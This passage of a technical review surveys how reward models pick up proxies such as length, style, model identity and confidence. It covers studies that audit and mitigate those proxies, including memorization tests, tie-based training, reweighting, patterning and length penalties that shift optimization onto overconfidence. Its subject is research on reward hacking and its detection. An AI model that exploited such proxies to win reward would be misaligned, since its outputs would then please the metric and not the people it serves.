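Here $t$ is one of the two texts in pair $i$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for the prompt's contribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the imprint, the number of points by which texts with the feature outscore texts without it when the other labelled features are equal.

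The dataset was meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues compared two public reward models, only one of which was trained on it. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without this training and 2.09 in the model with it. The imprint of eloquence, which the dataset was not meant to teach, was 1.40 without the training and 0.81 with it. Both models' scores span about 14 points, so the figures are roughly comparable. The training seems to have had the intended effect, although eloquent texts still scored higher than less eloquent ones.

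A feature can have a large imprint even when it has no effect on the reward. Suppose a reward model gives two points for correctness and nothing for eloquence. Half of the answers are correct, and 70 per cent of the correct answers are eloquent, as are 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. Then 64 per cent of eloquent answers are correct, compared with 33 per cent of the others, so a regression of reward on eloquence alone gives eloquence an imprint of 0.61 points. Adding correctness to the regression removes this false imprint only if the correctness labels are accurate. Revel and colleagues found that some of their labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

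The trained reward model also scored 26 per cent of the pairs against the human label, even though it was trained on these pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong. Where GPT-4 Turbo judged one response to be better, it agreed with the human label in 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models ranked as people had, but in only 34 per cent of the pairs that both ranked the other way. Either people mislabelled many pairs in the second group, or GPT-4 Turbo shares a bias with the reward models. Having people relabel those pairs blind could show which explanation is right.

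In a follow-up, Revel and colleagues had a small language model reword a random 1 per cent of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically clear effect. When rewording made a chosen response less positive, the odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the label rose by 13 per cent. Eloquence had no clear effect despite its imprint of 0.81, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of about 1,600 pairs.

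### Which pairs the reward model had to memorize

Regression and edits both examine a finished reward model. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) instead trained the same model many times on different data to find which pairs it gets right only if it was trained on them.

The human preferences came from two datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from roughly 1,400 people, who scored each response from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the responses came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, and a single model wrote all the responses.

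For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 training subsets and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They kept all of one person's pairs together, so that a reward model could not learn a person's taste from some pairs and apply it to the held-out ones. The memorization of a pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair held out}\big]$$

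where $P(y_w\succ y_l)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. Three invented pairs show how to read it:

| Pair | Probability when seen | Probability when held out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, detailed answer won | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A one-word answer won | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A pair that the model never learns | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows have the same memorization for opposite reasons, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two probabilities separately.

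To explain the results, they used automatic tools to measure 84 features of each response, covering its length, complexity, emotions, politeness, sycophancy, type of conversational act, and behaviours such as refusing or adding a disclaimer. They added the datasets' information about the people and the models, then used a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from all these data. They calculated each feature's contribution with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The network accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

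#### Model identity in PRISM

The strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM was which models had written the two responses. The reward models never received this information, so they must have inferred it from the text. They consistently scored responses from some of the 21 models higher than others, and their ranking of the models was nearly the same as people's.

The reward models did somewhat worse on training pairs where a less favoured model's response won, and much worse on such pairs they had not trained on. They had apparently learned that certain models' responses usually win, and had to memorize the exceptions. People judged each response to produce the labels in PRISM, so a reward model can learn to recognize which model wrote a response even when nobody labels pairs by model size.

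Some of the exceptions may be labelling mistakes, and even a reward model that judged quality perfectly could match those only by memorizing them. Models that people favour also tend to write better answers, and the study did not control for answer quality. Relabelling a sample of the most memorized pairs would show how many were mislabelled.

#### The recruitment wave in Community Alignment

One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so model identity can't affect the results there. The strongest predictor was how clearly people preferred the chosen response, followed by information about the people. Most of the latter effect came from people with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models predicted these people's held-out choices much less well.

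Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or choice of topics. But nearly nine in ten of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized an artefact of how the data was collected.

That conclusion is hard to confirm because education and recruitment wave almost always go together in this dataset. People in the second wave may have worked under different conditions, or people with less education may want different things from a chatbot. They made up only about 14 per cent of the participants, so a reward model would predict their choices badly if it mostly learned what everyone else prefers. In that case, the labels record a real preference that the reward model fails to learn, and treating those labels as an artefact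 would make that failure worse.

#### Length and compliance

In both datasets, the reward models predicted held-out choices better when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one. They had to memorize pairs in which the simpler response was chosen. A separate analysis of PRISM also found that the most memorized pairs typically had brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

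The reward models similarly did better when the chosen response did what the user asked and the rejected one did not, and much worse when the chosen response was a refusal. In PRISM, pairs in which the chosen response included a disclaimer or commented on its own limits also had high memorization. A reward model with these biases would tend to score a justified refusal too low when it meets a new kind of harmful request.

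#### How far the results reach

The main runs used the small model Llama-3.2-1B and trained only about 2 per cent as many parameters as it contains. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version on PRISM with the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, training on each pair eight times and holding it out twice. The two models' memorization scores were strongly correlated, and the same groups of features mattered most. This makes it less likely that the findings are specific to the smallest model, but it provides little evidence about reward models with tens of billions of parameters.

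The researchers also trained for longer than usual, making three passes through the data so that memorization would be easier to measure. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass, and on PRISM the extra passes lowered it from 65 to 63 per cent. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorization.

With PRISM, the training loss also accounted for how strongly each person preferred the chosen response. This may partly explain why pairs with a strong preference were among the most memorized, although the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength.

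The paper describes its findings as associations. It directly measures whether training on a pair changes the prediction for that pair, but it infers the role of length or model identity from a regression, which has the same weakness as a feature imprint. Editing the responses could test those explanations.

### Do named scores measure what their names suggest?

Some reward models give several named scores, which should make them easier to audit. *reward-lens* (2026) describes one such model, ArmoRM, which has 19. A separate network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, and the model combines them into one reward. A response's safety score may therefore have a large effect on the reward for one prompt and almost none for another.

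Whether a score measures the quality it is named for also depends on how it was trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, using a reward model that averages five scores, each from 1 to 5, to get the reward. They took 200 good responses and had a language model write five damaged versions of each, one for each named quality. People checked and corrected the edits.

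| Quality damaged | Average fall in the matching score | Responses whose matching score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance with instructions | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity to style and context | 0.174 | 100% |

In all five cases, the matching score fell the most, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the scores distinguish the qualities.

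Someone who uses the scores sees a low score and wants to know what caused it. The compliance score fell by 0.858 points when the editor damaged clarity, but by only 0.633 points when the editor damaged compliance itself. A low compliance score may therefore mean that a response is badly organized, not that it ignores the instructions. A full audit has to check which kind of damage lowers each score the most, as well as which score each kind of damage lowers the most.

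The combined reward has a related weakness, in that it penalized poor presentation more than twice as much as factual errors. Damaging clarity lowered two of the five scores by a total of 1.787 points, which reduces the reward by about 0.36 if the other three stay the same. Damaging accuracy can't have reduced it by more than 0.153, because no score fell further than that.

Both comparisons depend on how severe the edits were. The editor may have made responses very unclear but added only minor factual errors, or the unclear versions may have broken formatting instructions. The editor was also one of the two language models whose ratings had trained the scores, so the test may partly measure agreement with how that model rates each quality. A stronger test would compare edits that people had rated as equally damaging.

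Human ratings of ordinary responses can provide another check if the auditor chooses pairs in which people rate one response as more accurate and the two as equal in every other respect. In most other pairs, the better response is clearer, more accurate and more complete, so almost any of the scores would predict which one people prefer. If the accuracy score doesn't predict which response people rated as more accurate in the chosen pairs, its name is misleading.

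### What each test can establish

The tests answer different questions, so a positive result in one can't replace another.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on labelled features | Association: which features go with high scores | Whether the reward model responds to the feature or to something that accompanies it |
| Counterfactual edits | Causation: how much a particular edit changes the score | Other versions of the feature, and features that nobody thought to edit |
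| Training with and without each pair | Dependence on data: which pairs the model gets right only after seeing them | Whether a memorized pair is an exception to a proxy, a slip or an unusual taste |

The memorization test can miss a proxy that has no exceptions in the training data. In the document example, the excerpt answer wins every time. If the text reveals which answer came from the excerpt, the reward model can learn this rule from any large sample of the pairs and apply it to the rest. It will then predict the held-out labels almost perfectly, including the 200 wrong ones, so memorization will be close to zero. The test is better suited to labels from people, who sometimes choose against the proxy.

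An edit can change the traces that a source leaves in an answer, even though it can't change where the answer came from. Suppose a regression finds that answers citing fewer clauses score higher. The auditor picks answers that cite two clauses for the same fact, deletes one citation, and checks that the remaining clause still supports the answer. If the score rises by 0.75 points on average, the reward model is responding to the number of citations or to the length of the answer. To tell which, the auditor can replace the deleted citation with a neutral phrase of the same length.

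None of this shows whether shorter citations are better, so people also have to compare the edited answers, without knowing their scores. If most also prefer a single citation, the reward may be justified. If they see no difference, or want both clauses to check the answer, the auditor has found a proxy. A test on existing responses may still miss what an optimized policy would write.

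## What happens when a proxy is removed

Once an audit finds a proxy, the developer can change the preference pairs, each pair's weight in training, or the reward itself. Most of these remedies reduce reliance on the targeted feature, but they don't always improve the policy, because optimization can shift to other features.

### Correcting, matching and adding pairs

The most direct remedy is to relabel conflict pairs by the intended criterion. In the document example, the reward ranks conflict pairs correctly once more than half of the 200 have the right label, but the proxy keeps much of its weight. If the developer corrects 150 of them, the best weights in the two-feature calculation with $\lambda=0.01$ change from 0.54 on support and 3.19 on the excerpt to 2.35 and 1.38. Correcting all 200 still leaves a weight of 0.54 on the excerpt, because the two features usually agree and the penalty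 on large weights favours splitting the weight between them.

Matching makes the two responses in a pair equal on the proxy. A developer can write both answers from the same text, as SoLoPO does, or keep only pairs of similar length. A matched pair doesn't push the proxy's weight in either direction, so it can't teach the model to favor the proxy, but it also can't undo a preference for the proxy that the starting model already has. Matching also works only for the features the developer thought of, which is why matching average lengths barely helped in the earlier safety experiments.

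Counterfactual pairs supply evidence against the proxy. For instance, a developer can pair a plain, well-supported answer with an unsupported one that has headings and bold text, and mark the plain one as chosen. The RRM method automates this by marking responses written for other prompts as rejected, so even a long, polished answer loses if it addresses the wrong question. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that RRM's guarantee depends on an assumed causal structure as well as on this labelling rule.

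*BiasReducer* tested two such methods as baselines on five public reward models. In RM-Bench's hard split, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Average accuracy on this split rose from 52.5 per cent to 56.8 per cent with an RRM-based method and to 54.5 per cent with fine-tuning on rewrites that targeted single attributes. On arena votes in which style and preference conflict, both methods improved four of the models and made the fifth slightly worse.

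### Why a tie pushes only against the spurious weight

A tie consists of two equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature, with a coin flip deciding which one to mark as chosen. Let $m$ be the margin by which the policy favours one of them. Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when $m=0$, and rises to 1.13 when $m=2$.

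Suppose the policy favours a bulleted list over the same content in prose by two points. When the coin picks the list, the update widens this margin with a strength of $1-\sigma(2)=0.12$. When it picks the prose, the update narrows the margin with a strength of 0.88. On average, the updates narrow the margin with a strength of 0.38. If the policy had no preference, both strengths would be 0.5 and the updates would cancel on average.

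In the log-linear model with core and spurious features, the gradient of this loss is zero for the core weights. For the spurious weights it is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac m2\Big)\,d$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two responses. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which shrinks the margin. The core weights can still change, but only because the ordinary pairs then need a different fit.

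Coin-flip labels on equally good answers therefore have no average effect on the first update, when the policy has no preference, but they counteract a preference once it develops one. If the developer adds 1,000 ties to the 1,000 excerpt-labelled pairs and uses no penalty on the weights, the two-feature fit gives support a weight of 1.00 and the excerpt a weight of 0.90. The reward then ranks conflict pairs correctly, although 200 labels are still wrong. With fewer than about 890 ties, the proxy still has the larger weight. As the number of ties grows, the proxy's weight approaches zero and the weight on support approaches 1.39, as it would if the wrong labels were random errors.

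Relabelling can achieve the same result, so ties are the better choice when they are easier to make than conflict pairs are to find. This is likely for formatting, because a program can strip it out. It is less likely for an answer's source, because someone would have to check that the two answers are equally well supported.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties have little effect on training, because a policy that already rates both responses equally learns nothing from a tie between them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya et al., October 2026) compared two methods of choosing ties from a larger pool with random selection. Both methods start from a policy trained on the ordinary pairs.

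The first method estimates each tie's *influence*, meaning how much adding it would reduce reliance on spurious features. Influence depends on how strongly the tie pushes on the model's weights and whether that push still opposes the current reliance after the ordinary pairs have refitted the core weights. Some ties increase the reliance instead. Moya and colleagues prove that choosing the ties with the largest predicted reductions is optimal when the ties have little total weight in training. However, the calculation needs gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which take a lot of compute to get for a language model.

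The second method ranks ties by the size of the margin $|m|$, which only requires running the policy and the reference model on each response. If the differences between tied responses follow a particular Gaussian distribution, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

Moya and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One task was a version of the earlier hotel choice. In the other, the safer of two responses was always preferred. That response usually had more emojis than the alternative in training but fewer in the test. The ties for this task paired each safe response with a copy that had no emojis.

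| Accuracy when the spurious correlation reverses | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties chosen by margin did better than 750 random ones. Compared with choosing by influence, choosing by margin worked about as well on hotels and better on emojis, so it seems to lose little while taking less compute.

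Both tasks used exact edits. Moya and colleagues do not settle how to build reliable ties from ordinary text or how many to use. Choosing ties by margin could make faulty ones a bigger problem. If rewriting a list as prose drops an important fact, a good policy should strongly prefer the original, so this false tie gets a large margin and ranks high. Training on it would teach the policy to ignore the fact. A developer should check the highest-ranked ties by hand before using them.

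### Reducing the weight of fragile pairs

DynaCF, the method from Liu and colleagues, keeps every pair and label but gives less weight to pairs whose ranking depends on surface features. Before training, fixed rules produce edited copies of each chosen response that neutralize formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores these copies, and the pair gets the weight

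$$w=\max\big(0.1,\;1-\bar\Delta-\mu\bar F\big)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in margin, $\bar F$ is the share of copies that score below the rejected response, and $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for such flips. A pair whose margin changes by 0.3 points without any flips gets a weight of 0.7.

If the chosen response is already plain, the edits change little, so the pair keeps nearly its full weight. DynaCF therefore probably shifts training towards pairs in which a plain response won. It can do little if the same edit changes every margin by a similar amount, because lowering all the weights equally only slows training.

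DynaCF raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent, while accuracy on the easy split barely changed, from 91.3 to 91.1. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hard split rose from 49.8 to 54.4. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, Qwen3-4B's hard-split accuracy fell to 38.5 per cent, lower than with no reweighting. They explain that an untrained reward model has not yet learned to rely on any shortcut, so its scores identify the wrong pairs.

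The reward model improved partly because it relied less on style and partly because it became better at judging correctness. On the log-odds scale, the score on the normal split, where styles match, rose by about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B, and the gaps between the splits shrank by about 0.2.

### Patterning

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, derives the weights from the benchmark itself. Wang and colleagues started from the Gemma 2 9B reward model described earlier, which they had trained on 74,508 usable pairs. They then sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters and recorded how the losses varied together. For training pair $j$ and benchmark split $i$, they computed

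$$\chi_{ij}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\;\ell_j-L\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average loss over all training pairs. If versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well tend to do badly on the hard split, then giving that pair more weight should make the hard split worse.

Next they chose a target, which was to raise the loss on the easy split by 2 units and lower it by 1 on the normal split and by 2 on the hard split. Inverting the matrix $\chi$ turns the target into a weight for each pair:

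$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d\mu)_j$$

Here $d\mu=(2,-1,-2)$ is the target, $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and Wang and colleagues swapped the labels of those pairs and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. They also tried a finer target, with separate goals for each split in five domains.

| Training of the 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
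|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, three goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen goals | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three goals, patterning raised the score on the hard split by 14.2 points and lowered it on the easy split by 14.0. The drop on the easy split was intended, because a reward model that relies on style gets many easy pairs right for the wrong reason. Before patterning, a more elaborate style shifted the log-odds by about 1.1 in either direction. Afterwards, it added 0.22 when it favoured the correct response and subtracted 0.54 when it favoured the incorrect one. The contribution of correctness fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.80. Unlike DynaCF, patterning made the reward model less sensitive to style without making it better at identifying correct responses.

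The effect varied by domain. On the hard split, accuracy rose by 36.0 points in chat but only 0.3 in code.

#### The safety regression

The most serious side effect was on prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer, where accuracy on the easy split fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the push against length had also weakened training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs in which a refusal was rejected in favour of a non-refusal more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 per cent of them had a negative weight, so their labels had been swapped.

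To test this explanation, they reset the weights of those pairs to 1 and retrained. The loss on the easy safety split shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on the hard split stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. The pairs accounted for about 70% of the loss on the easy split. Length was a proxy in much of the data, but in these pairs it coincided with a legitimate preference for answering over refusing.

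The finer target also avoided most of this damage, losing only 1.7 points on the easy safety split. But it swapped the labels of 18 per cent of all pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

#### Cost and transfer

Computing the covariances took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, but the weights can be reused. With three goals, they raised the score on the hard split by 16.0 points for the 2B model in the same family and by 13.6 for the 27B model, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

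Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so the gain on its hard split partly reflects training towards that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings. A stronger test would use style conflicts from real users' votes, which played no part in setting the weights.

### Penalties and separated scores

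A developer can also leave the training data alone and correct the reward. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character or token. A more flexible one, length calibration, estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared the two on public reward models:

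| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| GRM, length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Calibration nearly equalized GRM's scores on the three splits, as one would hope, but it reversed FsfairX's bias, so FsfairX now favoured the plainer response. FsfairX's average over the splits stayed at 71.3 per cent, and the reversal would not have been visible from that figure alone.

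Shinoda and colleagues proposed a gentler method. It finds internal units whose activity follows length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the prompt, and fixes each unit's activity at its median value. The method had little effect on RM-Bench, raising GRM's hard score by 1.9 points and lowering FsfairX's by 0.8.

They then used each version of FsfairX to label pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The length penalty lowered the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.7 to 46.9 per cent but raised its length-corrected win rate from 37.8 to 44.0 per cent. Whether the penalty helped therefore depends on whether the judge's preference for longer answers counts as part of the criterion.

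Penalties can also apply during reward-model training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds a loss term for the squared correlation between the reward and each of several shortcut features. It also requires a larger margin when the two responses have similar shortcut features, which increases the loss on pairs that a shortcut can't explain.

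Penalizing a reward's correlation with length can remove useful information. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.3 because complete answers need more words. A reward equal to true quality would be penalized for having that same correlation with length, while a reward that undervalued completeness could avoid the penalty.

Splitting the reward into separate scores has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier design in which a reward model has two outputs, one of which isolates the contribution of length, so that a developer can drop it when training the policy. But if longer answers won partly because they were more complete, dropping that output may also remove some of the reward for completeness.

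### A length penalty that raised confidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* examines what happens to other features when a developer penalizes length. The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a public reward model and the reward

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. There were four runs for each value.

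| Average result | No penalty | Penalty with $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not clearly change. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started.

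The paper calls this shift of optimization pressure from the penalized feature to another one *reward bias substitution*. In the proposed mechanism, a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" because they take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, so much of the drop may have another cause. For example, the policy may have stopped recalling relevant facts before answering, which would hurt open questions more than multiple-choice ones. A length penalty that exempts hedges would test the substitution explanation. If confidence then stayed level and accuracy still fell, substitution would not explain the loss. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

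### What counts as removing one feature

To describe such cases in general, *Reward Bias Substitution* starts with a fixed *audit set* of responses and a list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length and confidence. A linear regression of the reward on these features gives each one a coefficient $g_i$, the reward model's measured reliance on it. A single-feature mitigation is any change to the reward that brings $g_i$ closer to zero for the targeted feature. The standard example subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

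$$\tilde R'(x,y)=\tilde R(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Repeating the regression on the same audit set now gives a coefficient of exactly zero for the targeted feature and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The mitigation is therefore bound to pass this audit, regardless of its effect on the policy.

The paper therefore defines the outcomes by comparing two optimized policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the changed reward:

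| True quality of the policy's responses | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to estimate $g_i$, since a different set may give a different correction.

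Under these definitions, any shift in another spurious feature counts as substitution, even if the reward for that feature didn't cause it, so the length-penalty experiment counts as harmful substitution whichever mechanism lowered accuracy.

### Why a fixed audit set cannot tell the outcomes apart

The paper proves that no score computed on the audit set alone can distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every audited response. The proof keeps the audit set, the reward and the correction the same, and changes only the model that optimization starts from. Every audit score stays the same, but the optimized policy changes because optimization reweights the starting model's own responses.

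A simple case shows how the outcomes separate. Suppose the features of the starting model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Optimization then shifts the average of every feature by $\Sigma$ times the weights, divided by $\beta$. If a correction removes a weight of $g_1$ on length, the average of feature $j$ changes by

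$$-\frac{g_1\,\Sigma_{j1}}{\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_{j1}$ is the covariance between feature $j$ and length in the starting model's responses.

With $g_1=0.2$, $\beta=0.1$ and each feature measured in standard deviations, removing the length bonus shortens the average response by 2 standard deviations. If longer responses hedge more, so that length and confidence have a covariance of −0.3, average confidence rises by 0.6. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same. By the same rule, true quality falls if the starting model's longer responses tend to be better and rises if they tend to be worse. All four combinations are possible, and a fixed set of other models' responses can't be used to estimate either covariance.

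Audit scores based only on rankings also don't measure the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. A correction that also changes the reward's scale can therefore change the strength of optimization without affecting ranking accuracy.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail in this way, but not how often. It also assumes that the audit set is independent of the starting model. A developer who samples the audit responses from the model about to be trained can estimate the covariances. Weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives a rough forecast of the optimized policy. The forecast becomes unreliable under strong optimization, when a few rare responses dominate the average.

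### Thirty papers and a proposed test

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish that its mitigation succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from *Reward Bias Substitution*'s own re-evaluation. Another 12 showed that optimized policies improved, but these works did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the true quality of an optimized policy changed.

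Length calibration, one of the re-evaluated methods, had reversed FsfairX's bias in Shinoda and colleagues' comparison. On AlpacaEval responses, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models, but this figure pools responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of these the correlation was larger in size than the original one. The pooled figure is therefore the wrong measure for selection among several responses, which always compares answers to a single prompt.

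The proposed test has four parts:

- Optimize against the corrected reward, either by selecting the best of several responses or with a short training run, and measure the true quality of the result.
- Track features other than the targeted one, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the scale of the reward before and after the correction.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

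The paper proves that measuring true quality and the other spurious features in both optimized policies is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because those same quantities define the outcomes. Measuring them is harder because true quality needs a trustworthy judge, and a clean result rules out problems only in the features that someone tracked.

In the document example, suppose the developer finds that the reward favours answers with fewer citations and corrects for it. The test would compare policies optimized with and without the correction. People would check whether the document supports a sample of the answers, and a program would count words, hedges and citations. If the corrected reward led to more citations, including more of irrelevant clauses, an audit of the original answers could easily miss the problem.

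### What benchmark gains still show

A mitigation method's benchmark gain is evidence that the reward model relies less on the named feature for responses like those in the benchmark, provided the gain appears as a smaller gap between the splits. A higher score on the hard split can also come from better judgement of correctness, as part of DynaCF's gain did. After patterning, style had much less influence on how the reward model ranked RM-Bench pairs, which is consistent with the theorem.

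*BiasReducer* edits the last layer of a reward model to weaken the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It trained two policies against one reward model before and after the edit, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the responses. With the edited reward model, Qwen3-4B's responses were higher in quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10), less wordy and less sycophantic. Llama-3.2-3B's responses were also less wordy and less sycophantic, but their quality was the same. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, but the comparison doesn't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

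The label "contaminated success" is also open to objection. If answers become more accurate and slightly more confident, many developers would accept that tradeoff, and the added confidence may even be justified. A shift in another feature is a reason to check whether quality fell, but it doesn't prove harm.

A developer needs more evidence to train a policy with the corrected reward than to filter an existing dataset with it. For filtering, people can audit a sample of the dataset and check whether the corrected reward keeps better responses. Training a policy produces responses that no existing dataset contains, so the developer has to examine those as well.
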